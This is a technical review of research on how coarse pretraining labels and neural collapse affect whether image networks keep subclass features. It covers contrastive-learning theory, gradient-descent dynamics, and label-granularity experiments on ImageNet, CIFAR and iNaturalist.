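The amount of collapse doesn't explain this ranking. On CIFAR-100, Koromilas and colleagues measured the average squared distance between training images of the same class, after rescaling, as 1.05 with cross-entropy, 0.61 with the fixed simplex and 0.06 with NONL. The fixed simplex transferred worst, although its collapse was between the other two. This comparison is indirect, because the distances come from networks trained on CIFAR-100, while the transfer tests started from larger-scale pretraining. NONL's success shows that a strongly collapsing loss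 can produce features that transfer well, but the fixed simplex result shows that the target geometry alone does not ensure this. Both methods also changed how the networks learned, which could matter more than the final amount of collapse.

The results varied most on a dataset of car models, where the fixed simplex scored 9.8 per cent, cross-entropy 25.9 and NONL 38.1. Car models are fine-grained classes, but the dataset would test coarse-to-fine transfer only if pretraining had put many of them under one label. Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They tested transfer from large-scale pretraining to smaller tasks, and they accept that collapsed features may make it hard to distinguish subclasses of a coarse class.

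## Whether coarse labels erase subclass features or never teach them

Suppose a linear probe on the company's network can't separate beagles from whippets. The network may have learned the difference and then lost it, or it may never have learned it. This matters to the kennel club because engineers usually save copies of a network during training, and an early copy might still contain the difference if training on "dog" later erased it. If the network never learned the difference, no copy will contain it, and the company would need other labels or a different loss function.

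Yihao Xue and colleagues argue in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) that supervised contrastive training erases subclass features. Hong, Cui and colleagues argue in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) that a network trained on coarse labels hardly learns them in the first place. Both teams appeal to simplicity bias, gradient descent's tendency to settle on simple solutions when more complicated ones fit the training data equally well. Researchers usually credit this bias with helping networks generalise, but in these two accounts it does harm, because the simplest way to recognise dogs leaves out the features that distinguish breeds.

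### A model with coats and backgrounds

Xue and colleagues describe an image as a sum of a few features and some noise:

$$x=y\,\phi_1v_1+(s\,\phi_2+\mu)\,v_2+\rho\,\phi_kv_k+\xi .$$

The vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. In the paper's example, the class feature $v_1$ separates dogs ($y=1$) from cats ($y=-1$), and the subclass feature $v_2$ separates fluffy animals ($s=1$) from smooth ones ($s=-1$). The third term is an irrelevant feature, such as a grass or forest background, and each image gets one at random from a list. The numbers $\phi$ set the strength of each feature, and $\mu$ is the average of the subclass feature over the dataset. The noise $\xi$ has length $\sigma$ and points along a single randomly chosen axis.

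The training set contains $m$ altered copies of each of $n$ images, and the copies of an image differ only in their noise. The number of dimensions $d$ must be much larger than $(mn)^2$, which makes it very unlikely that any two of the $mn$ copies share a noise axis, just as two people in a small group rarely share a birthday.

The network is a linear map, $f(x)=Wx+b$, with at least three outputs, which serve as the features. The loss is a relative of SupCon that is easier to analyse:

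$$\mathcal L=-2\,\operatorname{Ave}_{\text{same class}} f(x)\cdot f(x')\;+\;\operatorname{Ave}_{\text{all pairs}}\big(f(x)\cdot f(x')\big)^2 .$$

With two equally large classes, this equals the average of $(f(x)\cdot f(x')-a)^2$ over all pairs, up to a constant, where $a$ is 2 for two images of the same class and 0 otherwise. At the minimum, the training set therefore collapses completely, with all dogs sharing one feature vector of squared length 2 and all cats sharing another at right angles to it.

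### Why the loss alone does not decide the matter

Xue and colleagues prove that this collapse need not extend to new images, and a small construction shows how. Take $\mu=0$, and start with weights that use only the class feature and leave the third output at zero. Then let the third output respond to the coat with strength $r$. On its own, this change would separate fluffy training dogs from smooth ones and raise the loss. But each training copy has its own noise axis, so the weights can use that axis to cancel the coat response for that copy alone. This leaves the training features unchanged and the loss at its minimum. A new photograph almost certainly has a noise axis that no training copy has, so its coat response is not cancelled, and a linear classifier can identify the coat from the third output almost without error.

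Such a network keeps the subclass feature by memorising the noise in every training image, which takes large weights. With 5,000 training copies, $\phi_2=1$ and noise of length 2, the coat response adds $r^2$ to the sum of squared weights, and the cancellations add another $1{,}250\,r^2$. The minimum-norm minimiser, the network with the smallest sum of squared weights among those with minimal loss, therefore has $r=0$.

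The theorems show that if $\mu=0$, the minimum-norm minimiser does not respond to the coat, and no linear classifier on its features can predict the subclass of a new image better than chance. If $\mu$ is not zero, a trace of the coat can remain, because the weights can use the coat's average to supply part of the offset $b$. The trace is at most of order $\sigma/\sqrt{mn}$, so a larger training set makes the collapse on new images more complete.

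Graf and colleagues' theorem on SupCon covers only training images. These results show why the loss alone is not enough to extend it to new images, since the minimiser a network reaches depends on the path gradient descent takes.

### How gradient descent picks up a feature it does not need

To include the offset, give every image an extra coordinate that is always 1. Let $M^+$ be the average of $\bar x\bar x^{\top}$ over the two class means $\bar x$, and let $M$ be the average of $xx^{\top}$ over all training copies. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of gradient descent changes the weights to

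$$W_{t+1}=W_t+4\eta\,\big(W_tM^+-W_tMW_t^{\top}W_tM\big).$$

Training starts from tiny weights. The last term contains three factors of $W_t$, so at first it is negligible, and $M^+$ determines what grows.

In the coordinates for offset, class and coat, the mean dog is $(1,\phi_1,\mu)$ and the mean cat is $(1,-\phi_1,\mu)$, so $M^+$ amplifies two directions. The class axis has strength $\phi_1^2$, and a combination of the offset and the coat has strength $1+\mu^2$. Each step multiplies the response along a direction of strength $s$ by $1+4\eta s$. For $\phi_1=\mu=1$ and $\eta=0.05$, the values Xue and colleagues chose for a simulation, the factors are 1.2 for the class and 1.4 for the offset and coat. After 20 steps, the response to the class has grown about 38-fold and the response to the offset and coat about 840-fold.

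This is the reason for the condition in their theorem on early training. If $\mu$ is a non-zero constant with $1+\mu^2>\phi_1^2$, and both the noise and the initial weights are small, then with high probability the network soon responds substantially to the coat. A linear classifier can then tell fluffy dogs from smooth dogs, and fluffy cats from smooth cats, almost perfectly. The number of steps required grows only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink.

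The network learns the coat, even though it doesn't help separate dogs from cats, because its average across the dataset, $\mu$, is non-zero and so it appears in both class means. If $\mu$ were zero, the coat would drop out of $M^+$, and the network's response to it would never grow beyond its tiny initial value. Whether the model learns the coat and then erases it, or never learns it, therefore depends on whether $\mu$ is zero.

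### The forgetting that follows

Xue and colleagues observe that the network later loses the coat feature, but they do not prove that it must. Their simulated network had three outputs, so they could plot the entire feature space. At epoch 45, test images formed four well-separated groups: fluffy dogs, smooth dogs, fluffy cats and smooth cats. Later the two dog groups merged, and so did the two cat groups. The network's response to the coat had risen and then fallen, while its response to the class remained.

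They sketch an explanation based on the two terms in the update. As the weights grow, the term that shrinks them, which has three factors of $W_t$, catches up in size with the term that enlarges them. The matrix $M$ reflects both the coat's average and its variation from animal to animal, whereas $M^+$ reflects only the average. The shrinking term therefore acts on the coat more strongly than the enlarging term. In the simulation, the response to the coat peaked almost exactly when the two terms became equal in size.

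A full proof could instead show that gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm minimiser. The loss is equivalent to a matrix factorisation problem, and theorists still disagreed in 2023 about whether gradient descent on such problems favours small norm or low rank. The simulation also falls well outside the theorems' conditions, since it used 2,000 dimensions for 5,000 training copies and the theorems require far more than 25 million dimensions. This suggests that the rise and fall does not depend on extremely high dimensions, but the team's proofs do not cover the setting it plotted.

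The team also looked for the pattern in a real network. They trained a ResNet-18 with Khosla and colleagues' SupCon loss on CIFAR-100's 20 coarse labels for 1,000 epochs, and fitted linear probes for the 100 subclasses during training. Average subclass accuracy on test images rose for about 200 epochs and then fell to a low level, while coarse accuracy never fell. Xue and colleagues report a subclass accuracy of 26.1 per cent for SupCon on these labels, not far above the 20 per cent ceiling under complete collapse. Adding a contrastive loss that uses no labels raised it to 41.4 per cent, so the architecture can support higher subclass accuracy than SupCon alone produced.

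They also single out the subclasses "road", "rocket" and "sea", and note that some subclasses reached about 80 per cent before declining. These individual curves are weaker evidence than the average, because a probe on fully collapsed features can still classify every sea image correctly by labelling every natural landscape "sea". Doing so cannot raise the average above the ceiling, so the average's fall from a higher peak suggests that the features once contained more subclass information.

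The differences between subclasses may have become too small for the probe to learn rather than vanished, and rescaling the late features would help to check this. Either way, a copy saved around epoch 200 would have been more useful to someone like the kennel club than the finished network. Similarly, in Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran's fine-tuning experiments, copies saved later in coarse training adapted less well to the original classes.

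### Features that the coarse task does not require

Hong and colleagues start from how often each feature occurs. They treat an image as a collection of patches. In an ordinary, or "easy", photograph of a dog, some patches contain a feature common to all dogs, say a muzzle, some contain a feature found only in its breed, and the rest contain only noise. The features are equally strong and orthogonal. A "hard" photograph, such as a close-up of fur, has no muzzle patches. It also contains faint traces of the feature common to cats and one patch with unusually strong noise.

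Let each species have $k$ breeds, and let $d$ be the number of dimensions in a patch. The theorems require $k$ to exceed some power of $\log d$ but stay below a limit such as $d^{0.4}$. Hong and colleagues train a two-layer convolutional network with cross-entropy on easy photographs only, then test whether it can tell dogs from cats.

If the training labels are "dog" and "cat", the training loss and the error on easy test photographs both approach zero as $d$ grows. The error on hard photographs stays above a fixed positive level, even if training continues for any number of steps polynomial in $d$. If the labels are breeds, the network reaches an error close to zero on easy and hard photographs alike. (For this test, it answers "dog" whenever the breed with the highest score is a breed of dog.)

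*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, the 2024 version of the work, gives the clearest account of the proof. At the start of training, each feature has a small group of units that respond to it, all about equally strong as groups. Training strengthens a group each time its feature appears in an image. Muzzles appear in every dog photograph but the beagle feature in only one in $k$, so the muzzle units grow about $k$ times as fast. Once the muzzle response is large enough to classify the training images confidently, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks and growth nearly stops. By then the muzzle response is of order $\log d$, and the response to any breed is at most of order $(\log d)/k$. With 100 breeds and a muzzle response of 10, the breed response would be about 0.1.

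Breed labels remove this imbalance. Every photograph in the class "beagle" contains both the muzzle and the beagle feature, so the two groups of units grow at similar speeds. The network can then recognise a beagle as a dog even when its muzzle is out of view.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that training only on easy photographs exaggerates the effect. If the training set contained many hard photographs, the network could not reach a low loss without learning the breed features. They expect a few hard photographs to make less difference, because a network may overfit a finite dataset before it learns rare features, but they leave that case to future work. They also fix the output layer's weights and draw new images at every training step. Because the network has no fixed training set to fit, the theorem describes what it learns while becoming a good classifier, not the terminal phase in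 which neural collapse appears.

The theorem's main limitation for coarse-to-fine transfer is that it tests the network on naming the species. It shows that the network's breed response is too weak to outweigh distractions when the muzzle is missing. A linear probe trained on breed labels has an easier task, because it can magnify a weak response if the noise in those units is small. The theorem therefore shows that coarse labels leave breed features underdeveloped, which is a weaker conclusion than class collapse.

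### When each account applies

The two theories reach different conclusions, but in both, early training strengthens whatever features appear in the class averages. The coat feature appears there with size $\mu$, which can be large. A feature found only in beagles appears with size of about $1/k$, which is small when there are many breeds. We should therefore expect a network to learn early, and perhaps erase later, differences in features that most dogs have to some degree, such as size or coat length. We should also expect it to largely neglect markings found in only one breed. The same network could therefore erase some differences between breeds and neglect others.

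The loss should matter as well. SupCon acts directly on differences within a class and cross-entropy does not, so erasure is the more natural explanation for missing subclass features in a network trained with SupCon, and neglect in one trained with cross-entropy. The nearest evidence on ordinary classifiers comes from Yang and colleagues, whose network kept the original CIFAR-10 classes apart even in very long training. But its coarse classes were arbitrary pairs of those classes, a case neither theory covers.

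### Reconciling the experiments

Published subclass accuracies after coarse training range from nearly perfect to barely above the ceiling. The table lists the main results, all from 2022 and 2023.

| Experiment | Subclass accuracy, with ceiling in brackets (%) | Loss | Coarse classes | Architecture | Layer and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | above 93 (50) | Ordinary classifier training | 5 arbitrary pairs | ResNet-18 | Last layer before the classifier; linear probe on labels recovered by clustering |
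| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 51.8 (20) | SupCon plus cross-entropy | 2 natural classes, animals and vehicles | Small vision transformer | Final layer; linear probe on true labels |
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 56.1 (20) | SupCon plus cross-entropy | 20 natural classes | Small vision transformer | Final layer; linear probe on true labels |
| Xue and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 26.1 (20) | SupCon | 20 natural classes | ResNet-18 | Output embeddings; linear probe on true labels |

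The raw scores aren't comparable, because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many subclasses to confuse. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the ceiling and a network's fine-label accuracy is closed by coarse training. Chen and colleagues report that their transformer reached 90.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 67.5 on CIFAR-100 when trained with SupCon on the fine labels. Coarse training closed about 45 per cent of the gap on CIFAR-10 and 76 per cent on CIFAR-100. Yang's network closed practically all of it. The ResNet-18 that Xue's team trained closed about 13 per cent, if we use the transformer's 67.5 as a rough stand-in for its fine-label accuracy.

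About 19 of the 41 points between 93 and 51.8 accompany the change of loss, since the transformer scored 71.1 on the same animal and vehicle labels with cross-entropy alone. The other 22 points separate two networks that both received ordinary classifier training but differ in architecture and coarse classes. The transformer's general ability explains little of this gap, since it reached about 90 per cent when it had all ten labels. Weight decay doesn't explain it either, because Yang's team used it and Chen's did not, which should have favoured collapse in Yang's network, the one that preserved more. The unusual probe doesn't explain it, because one trained on true labels did about as well. The coarse classes are therefore the most likely source of much of the gap, though two architectures can be equally accurate on labelled classes and still preserve different amounts of information about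 unlabelled ones.

### What a shared feature changes

Nguyen and Kornblith's suggestion about shared features would explain why the coarse classes matter, since the members of "animal" share features and aeroplanes and dogs do not. In Hong's model, without the common feature, the network could lower its loss only by strengthening the features of each subclass until they can classify images by themselves. Yang and colleagues' four-cluster theorem covers this case.

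Subclass differences are also easier to erase when the subclasses share a feature. Once a network can recognise every animal by what animals have in common, it can drop the differences between them without misclassifying any. But if it dropped its aeroplane features, it could no longer recognise half of the class "aeroplane or dog". To collapse that class, it has to map two very different kinds of image to the same point. This is possible, but Graf and colleagues' experiments with random labels suggest that it is hard to achieve with SupCon training.

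The best-controlled evidence for this explanation comes from artificial data. Yang and colleagues trained one small network on pairs of clusters, half of them similar and half dissimilar, so the loss, architecture and number of classes were the same for both kinds of pair. The similar pairs showed clear subclass structure only when their centres were moved far enough apart. The comparison of natural and random groupings of CIFAR-100 gave the same result, with 20 coarse classes in both conditions. These tests measured the outcome with a ratio of distances or a t-SNE plot, so they establish the direction of the effect but not how much it reduces probe accuracy.

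Neglect alone also seems too weak to account for the lowest scores. Hong's mechanism weakens subclass features by a factor of roughly the number of subclasses in a coarse class, which is five for CIFAR-100 and six for CIFAR-10's animals. A linear probe can easily make up for a reduction of that size. The theorem relies on letting $k$ grow, so it would apply better to a label such as "dog" that covers hundreds of breeds. A score of 26.1 per cent on groups of five suggests that training also erases subclass features, which fits the decline that Xue's team saw after epoch 200.

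Shared features cannot explain why SupCon gave 56.1 per cent in one experiment and 26.1 in the other, because the images and the 20 coarse labels were the same. The difference may come from the loss. Chen and colleagues define a variant of SupCon that leaves the anchor's other classmates out of the denominator. In the earlier batch of dogs, cats and horses, moving the whippet 26 degrees from the beagles raised the beagle's loss by about 0.12 with Khosla and colleagues' version, but by less than 0.000002 with Chen's variant. Once the species are well apart, Chen's variant does almost nothing more to pull the breeds together. If Chen's team trained with the version they analysed, their training did much less to push the networks towards full collapse.

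Other differences could matter too. Chen's team added a cross-entropy classifier and used dropout and label smoothing. It also trained on batches of 128 images, while Xue's team used batches of 512. With 20 classes, each image shared its batch with about five others of its class in Chen's training and about 25 in Xue's. Length of training is a less likely cause, since Chen's 600 epochs came to about 234,000 updates and Xue's 1,000 epochs to only about 98,000, though the optimisers and learning rates also differed. The two teams may also have taken their features at different distances from the layer on which the contrastive loss acts.

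None of these papers varies the loss, the architecture, the number of coarse classes and their similarity one at a time while measuring probe accuracy. Two experiments that need fairly little compute would settle much of the disagreement. The first is to train a ResNet-18 on five natural pairs from CIFAR-10, such as cats with dogs and cars with lorries, and compare it with the same network trained on Yang's arbitrary pairs. The second is to train a single architecture on CIFAR-100's coarse labels with both versions of SupCon and with cross-entropy, fitting a probe every few epochs. Probe accuracy that rises and then falls would indicate that training erases subclass features, while accuracy that never rises far above the ceiling would indicate that the network never learns them.

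## How much accuracy coarser pretraining labels cost

To measure how much accuracy a network loses when it is pretrained with the label "dog" instead of breed labels, researchers can train the same network on the same photographs several times, changing only the labels, and compare the results on a task with finer classes. They don't need to know whether training erased the breed features or failed to learn them. Hong and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in 2023, alongside their theorems about coarse labels.

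Hong and colleagues used ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 12.7 million photographs with 21,843 labels. The labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, so they are easy to make coarser. Moving every label up one step turns "beagle" into "hound" and leaves 5,995 labels, and moving up nine steps leaves 38. The researchers trained a standard-size vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from scratch on each of six label sets. They then adapted each network to the thousand classes of ImageNet-1k, once by fine-tuning and once with a linear probe.

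| Steps up the hierarchy | Pretraining labels | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Linear-probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,843 | 82.51 | 81.45 |
| 1 | 5,995 | 81.28 | 78.33 |
| 2 | 2,281 | 80.26 | 75.66 |
| 4 | 519 | 77.53 | 68.95 |
| 6 | 160 | 75.53 | 63.65 |
| 9 | 38 | 72.75 | 57.35 |

None of these scores was a record even in 2023, but only the differences between rows matter here. Accuracy falls with each step to coarser labels, by a total of 9.8 points after fine-tuning and 24.1 with the probe. Hong and colleagues had the resources for only one pretraining run per label set, so the drop at any single step is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to produce such a steady decline.

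They mainly studied pretraining on finer labels than the downstream task needs, which is the opposite of the kennel club's situation. But the last three rows do test coarse-to-fine transfer. With only 519, 160 or 38 labels for 1,000 classes, many classes must share a label during pretraining, and the adapted network then has to tell them apart. In the rows for 5,995 and 2,281 labels, some pretraining labels are finer than the downstream classes and others are coarser. For example, beagles and basset hounds are separate classes in ImageNet-1k, but both become "hound" one step up the label hierarchy.

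Accuracy falls faster as more classes share a label. Between 21,843 and 2,281 labels, each halving of the label count lowers accuracy by about 0.7 points after fine-tuning and 1.8 points with the probe. Below 2,281 labels, each halving lowers it by about 1.3 and 3.1 points, respectively.

Even so, the coarsely trained networks were far from complete collapse. If their features had encoded only the pretraining label, the best possible accuracy on ImageNet-1k would have been about 52 per cent with 519 labels, 16 per cent with 160 and 4 per cent with 38. The probe on the 38-label network reached 57 per cent.

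### What fine-tuning repairs

Fine-tuning recovers about three-fifths of the accuracy the probe loses between the finest and coarsest labels. Someone like the kennel club, with a few hundred photographs of dogs, would probably recover less, because fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k uses about 1.28 million labelled photographs and the club would have far fewer from which to relearn the breeds.

The amount recovered also depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Hong and colleagues tried four learning rates for each network. At the lowest rate, the 38-label network reached 53.68 per cent accuracy, 27 points behind the network with the finest labels. The three networks with the coarsest labels all did best at the highest rate tried, so a higher rate might have narrowed the remaining gap.

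Coarse labels can also cancel the benefit of more pretraining data. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k alone reaches 77.91 per cent accuracy. The 519-label network was pretrained on about ten times as many photographs, yet it scored slightly lower. The 77.91 comes from another team's paper and a longer training run, so the number of labels at which pretraining stops helping is only approximate.

### An earlier and milder verdict

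Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, used WordNet to merge ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 coarse ones. They pretrained AlexNet, a small convolutional network from 2012, on each set of labels and fine-tuned it on other datasets. With the coarse labels, the detection score on PASCAL, where the task is to find 20 kinds of object in photographs, fell from 58.3 to 55.5. Accuracy on SUN, which has 397 kinds of scene, fell from 52.2 to 48.7 per cent. Without pretraining, the scores were 41.3 and 35.7, so pretraining on the coarse labels gave about four-fifths of the gain from pretraining on all 1,000 classes. Huh and colleagues concluded that learning fine distinctions is only marginally helpful for transfer.

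Huh and colleagues' numbers are closer to Hong's than this conclusion suggests. Going from 1,000 labels to 127 is about three halvings, so each halving lowered the score by roughly 0.9 points on PASCAL and 1.2 on SUN. The tasks and measures differ, and the close match may be partly luck. But the two teams seem to disagree mainly because Huh's team compared pretraining on coarse labels to no pretraining at all, while Hong's team compared it to pretraining on the finest labels available.

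Reducing the number of labels less sharply had little effect in the 2016 experiments. With 486 labels instead of 1,000, the PASCAL detection score fell by 1.7 points and SUN scene-recognition accuracy by 0.8, while the score for recognising people's actions rose by 0.6. Scene and action recognition were both slightly better with 753 or 918 labels than with all 1,000.

PASCAL and SUN don't test coarse-to-fine transfer directly, because their classes are not subclasses of the 127 labels. To test it, Huh and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier on ImageNet classes that the network had not been trained to separate. They report accuracy only about 15 per cent lower than for a network trained on all 1,000 classes. This classifier relies on distances between features, so the differences between subclasses can't have been tiny compared with the other variation in the features.

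Huh and colleagues cautioned that their conclusion might not generalize, because they had tested only AlexNet and suspected that PASCAL and SUN were too similar to ImageNet to be a hard test. They suggested trying tasks with little or no fine-tuning. This matters because, in Hong's probe results, freezing the backbone made the accuracy loss from coarse labels about two and a half times as large.

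### Wildlife, animal sounds and human perception

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, tested whether coarser labels also make networks less robust. They pretrained several architectures on ImageNet with between 5 and 1,000 labels, then fine-tuned them to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They measured robustness by comparing each network's score on photographs from new cameras with the score predicted from its performance on familiar cameras.

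Robustness fell slightly when the number of labels was cut from 1,000 to 232, stayed level at 85 and 37, and dropped noticeably at 17. Pretraining with even five labels was clearly better than no pretraining. The decline is less regular than in Hong's experiment, but robustness is a less direct measure of the features a network has learned. The ordinary species scores, which are closer to what the kennel club cares about, also tended to be higher with finer labels.

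The effect also appears in audio. In *Perch 2.0*, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained a network on recordings of birds and other animals and found that its frozen features transferred less well when the labels were coarser. They designed the model for biologists who fit a small classifier to frozen features, which is also the cheapest option for the kennel club.

One recent result seems to point the other way. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained networks on ImageNet with 2 to 64 labels and compared them with networks trained on 1,000. They made most of the coarse labels by splitting the photographs along the main directions of variation in an existing network's features. Networks trained with as few as eight labels were at least as similar to activity in the visual cortex of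 humans and macaques as the 1,000-label networks were. They also better matched people's judgements of which objects look alike.

These comparisons don't measure subclass accuracy. Mehta and Bonner list the distances between many pairs of images or objects, once for the network and once for the brain or for human judgements, and check whether the two lists rank the pairs similarly. A network can do well by placing animals, food and vehicles far apart, even if it confuses beagles with whippets. Mehta and Bonner say that recognising fine categories must require more than a handful of broad distinctions. Coarse labels can therefore improve a network's match to the brain or human judgements while lowering its subclass accuracy.

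### Why ever finer labels stop helping

Hong and colleagues tested whether pretraining labels should be as fine as possible, using half a million photographs from iNaturalist 2021, a collection of plants, animals and fungi labelled by biological classification. The downstream task was always to sort the photographs into 11 broad groups, so the experiment tests fine-to-coarse transfer. The table gives the error after fine-tuning, in per cent.

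| Pretraining labels | 11 | 13 | 51 | 273 | 1,103 | 4,884 | 6,485 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 5.25 | 5.40 | 5.10 | 4.83 | 4.79 | 4.82 | 4.84 |
| ResNet50 | 4.43 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.22 | 4.20 | 4.23 | 4.33 |

Hong and colleagues describe the curve as U-shaped, with the lowest error at 1,103 labels. The left side of the U is clear, but the right side is shallow. The ResNet34's rise from 4.79 to 4.84 per cent is no larger than the variation between runs, though the ResNet50's rise of 0.13 points is more convincing. The error rises steeply only when every photograph has its own label. The ResNet34's error then averaged 6.54 per cent, although the runs varied widely.

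Finer labels stop helping partly because each label has fewer examples. With 1,103 labels there are about 450 photographs per label, and with 6,485 there are 77. A network can then separate the labels by incidental details, such as the background of a few photographs, instead of learning what the species look like. ImageNet-21k has about 580 photographs for each of its 21,843 labels, which may be why finer labels never did harm in Hong's main experiment.

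The same team tried labels finer than those of ImageNet-1k, splitting each class into two, four or eight clusters of similar photographs. The error was 23.28 per cent without the split and between 23.4 and 23.8 per cent with it. Random splits did about as well as the clusters, so the network had learned nothing useful from the additional labels.

To help, finer labels must also pick out differences that matter for the later task. On iNaturalist, Hong and colleagues replaced the biological labels with clusters based on CLIP's image features. Clusters made separately within each of the 11 groups gave errors of 5.14 to 5.37 per cent, close to the 5.25 from pretraining on the 11 groups. Clusters that could cut across the groups gave 5.42 to 5.60. Random labels gave errors of at least 6.10, worse than the 5.87 of a network trained on the 11 groups without pretraining.

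Very fine labels can still be useful when added to coarser ones. Van Merriënboer and colleagues trained their network to name the species in a five-second clip and also to identify which of 1.5 million recordings the clip came from. An automated search used to tune the first phase of training gave this second task substantial weight. Unlike the one-label-per-photograph network, theirs also had species labels, and different clips from one recording shared a recording label.

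Whether fine labels help also depends on the size of the network relative to the amount of data. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, trained small networks on either two coarse classes or the eight subclasses inside them, then scored both on the coarse task. Fine labels helped when a network had many parameters for the amount of data, because they reduced overfitting. They hurt when data were plentiful and the network was small, because the network no longer fitted its training examples well.

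Whether fine labels helped also depended on how the classes were grouped. Fine labels never helped Pirovano and colleagues' networks on the coarse task when cats and dogs formed one class and cars and trucks the other, but they consistently helped when cats and trucks formed one class and dogs and cars the other. In the first grouping, a network can separate the classes without learning to tell a cat from a dog, so the fine labels only add work. In the second, it has to learn to tell them apart anyway.

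The best label granularity therefore depends on the downstream task. If the club only wanted to tell dogs from cats, a small network might not need breed labels.

### Merged classes or less supervision

None of these granularity studies measured NC1 or the spread of features within a class, so they don't show how collapsed the networks were or whether the most collapsed ones transferred worst. They therefore don't establish that neural collapse caused the 24-point fall in Hong's probe scores.

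Coarser labels also give a network less information about each photograph. A choice among $K$ labels carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is 14.4 bits for 21,843 labels and 5.2 for 38. With less information, a network might learn poorer features of every kind, including ones unrelated to subclasses. Hong's experiment merges classes and reduces the label information at the same time, so we can't tell from it how much of the accuracy loss comes from each.

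Other experiments help to separate them. Huh and colleagues also reduced the number of classes by dropping some instead of merging them. With a budget of 125,000 photographs, they compared 125 classes of 1,000 photographs each with 1,000 classes of 125 each. The smaller set of classes scored 50.6 on PASCAL against 49.8 for the larger set, and 42.2 on SUN against 42.3. A label carries about 7 bits with either these 125 classes or the 127 merged ones, but unlike merging, dropping classes barely changed the scores. Ramanujan and colleagues found that using a quarter as many classes, with four times as many photographs in each, did not change robustness.

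Dropping classes leaves the remaining ones distinct, while merging them gives different things the same label. The comparison therefore suggests that losing distinctions between classes matters more than having fewer bits per label. It isn't conclusive, because the 1,000-class network saw few examples of each class, which may have cancelled out an advantage from its more informative labels. The experiments that dropped classes also used far fewer photographs than those that merged them.

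Experiments that hold the number of labels fixed also show that the number of bits in the labels is a poor guide to what a network learns from them. Yang's team found that CIFAR-100's subclasses separated better when a network was trained on 20 arbitrary coarse classes than on the 20 official ones. In Mehta and Bonner's work, labels based on raw pixels produced features that were much less brain-like than those produced by the same number of labels based on a trained network's features.

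Even if merging classes causes most of the loss in accuracy, neural collapse may not be the reason. The networks may never have learned the subclass features well, as in Hong's theorems. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem can begin with a single step of gradient descent. In a wide two-layer network trained on two classes, that step makes the features depend strongly on an input's position along the direction from one class mean to the other.

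The step makes the features of two new classes less alike if the classes lie on opposite sides along this direction. If both lie on the same side, it makes their features more alike, and the effect grows with their similarity to the training class. In a network learning to tell dogs from cats, beagles and whippets would both lie far to the dog side, so their features would become more alike. Yoo and colleagues measure similarity by the inner product of average features, which also grows when the features get longer, so the result doesn't establish that a linear probe would fail. But the effect appears after a single step, so coarse labels can start to draw subclasses together long before the terminal phase of training, when neural collapse sets in.

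## How far real pretraining collapses, and in which layers

How much of this damage neural collapse could cause depends on how close ordinary pretraining comes to full collapse. Most networks that people reuse stop well short of it.

### How much variation is left

Collapse is nearly complete on easy datasets. In *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST and measured how far a class's features typically lie from their mean, as a fraction of that mean's length. The ratio was 0.00075, compared with the 0.33 they quote for ImageNet.

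They also read NC1 off the plots in Papyan and colleagues' 2020 paper. It is about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on the reduced version of ImageNet, even though training without data augmentation, as Papyan's team did, should favour collapse.

Ordinary ImageNet training leaves even more variation. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50s on the full dataset with cross-entropy and the usual random crops and flips, and stopped when accuracy on held-out images was highest. The networks had an NC1 of 21.2. They reached 93.6 per cent accuracy on the training images, so they never entered the terminal phase in which Papyan's team observed neural collapse.

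An NC1 of 21 sounds as if the classes must overlap completely, but the ratio is a poor guide to overall scatter when there are a thousand classes. It divides the scatter along each direction by the spread of the class means along that direction, so directions in which the means hardly differ can dominate the total. Kornblith and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a simpler class-separation index:

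$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}.$$

The distance between two feature vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The numerator is the average distance between images of the same class, and the denominator is the average over all pairs. The index is 0 if two images of the same class are no more alike than any two images, and 1 under complete collapse. For classes of equal size, it is also the share of the total variance that lies between classes after every vector is rescaled to length 1. The cross-entropy networks scored 0.349, which leaves 65 per cent of the variance within classes.

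Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for collapse in four datasets used to test robustness. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on photographs of birds and of celebrities, and the language model BERT on online comments and on pairs of sentences. They suspected that features collapse onto class means dominated by the most common kind of example, which would explain why classifiers fail on rare kinds. They abandoned this hypothesis because NC1 on the training data fell only in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. It also stayed within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data.

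This result concerns fine-tuning on two or three classes, so it is weak evidence about pretraining on many. Hill and colleagues may also have measured a different layer from most other work. Their feature vector for a photograph has 100,352 numbers, which is exactly 2,048 channels at each of 49 positions in the image. This suggests they took the features before the network averages over positions. If so, differences in where a bird appears in the picture count as variation within its class, and the averaged features, which the final classifier uses, may have collapsed further. Calculating NC1 exactly for vectors of this length would need about 150 gigabytes of memory, so the team estimated it from 3 or 10 random vectors. Such estimates are noisy, but a fall to anything like the MNIST values would still have been obvious.

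### What speeds collapse up or slows it down

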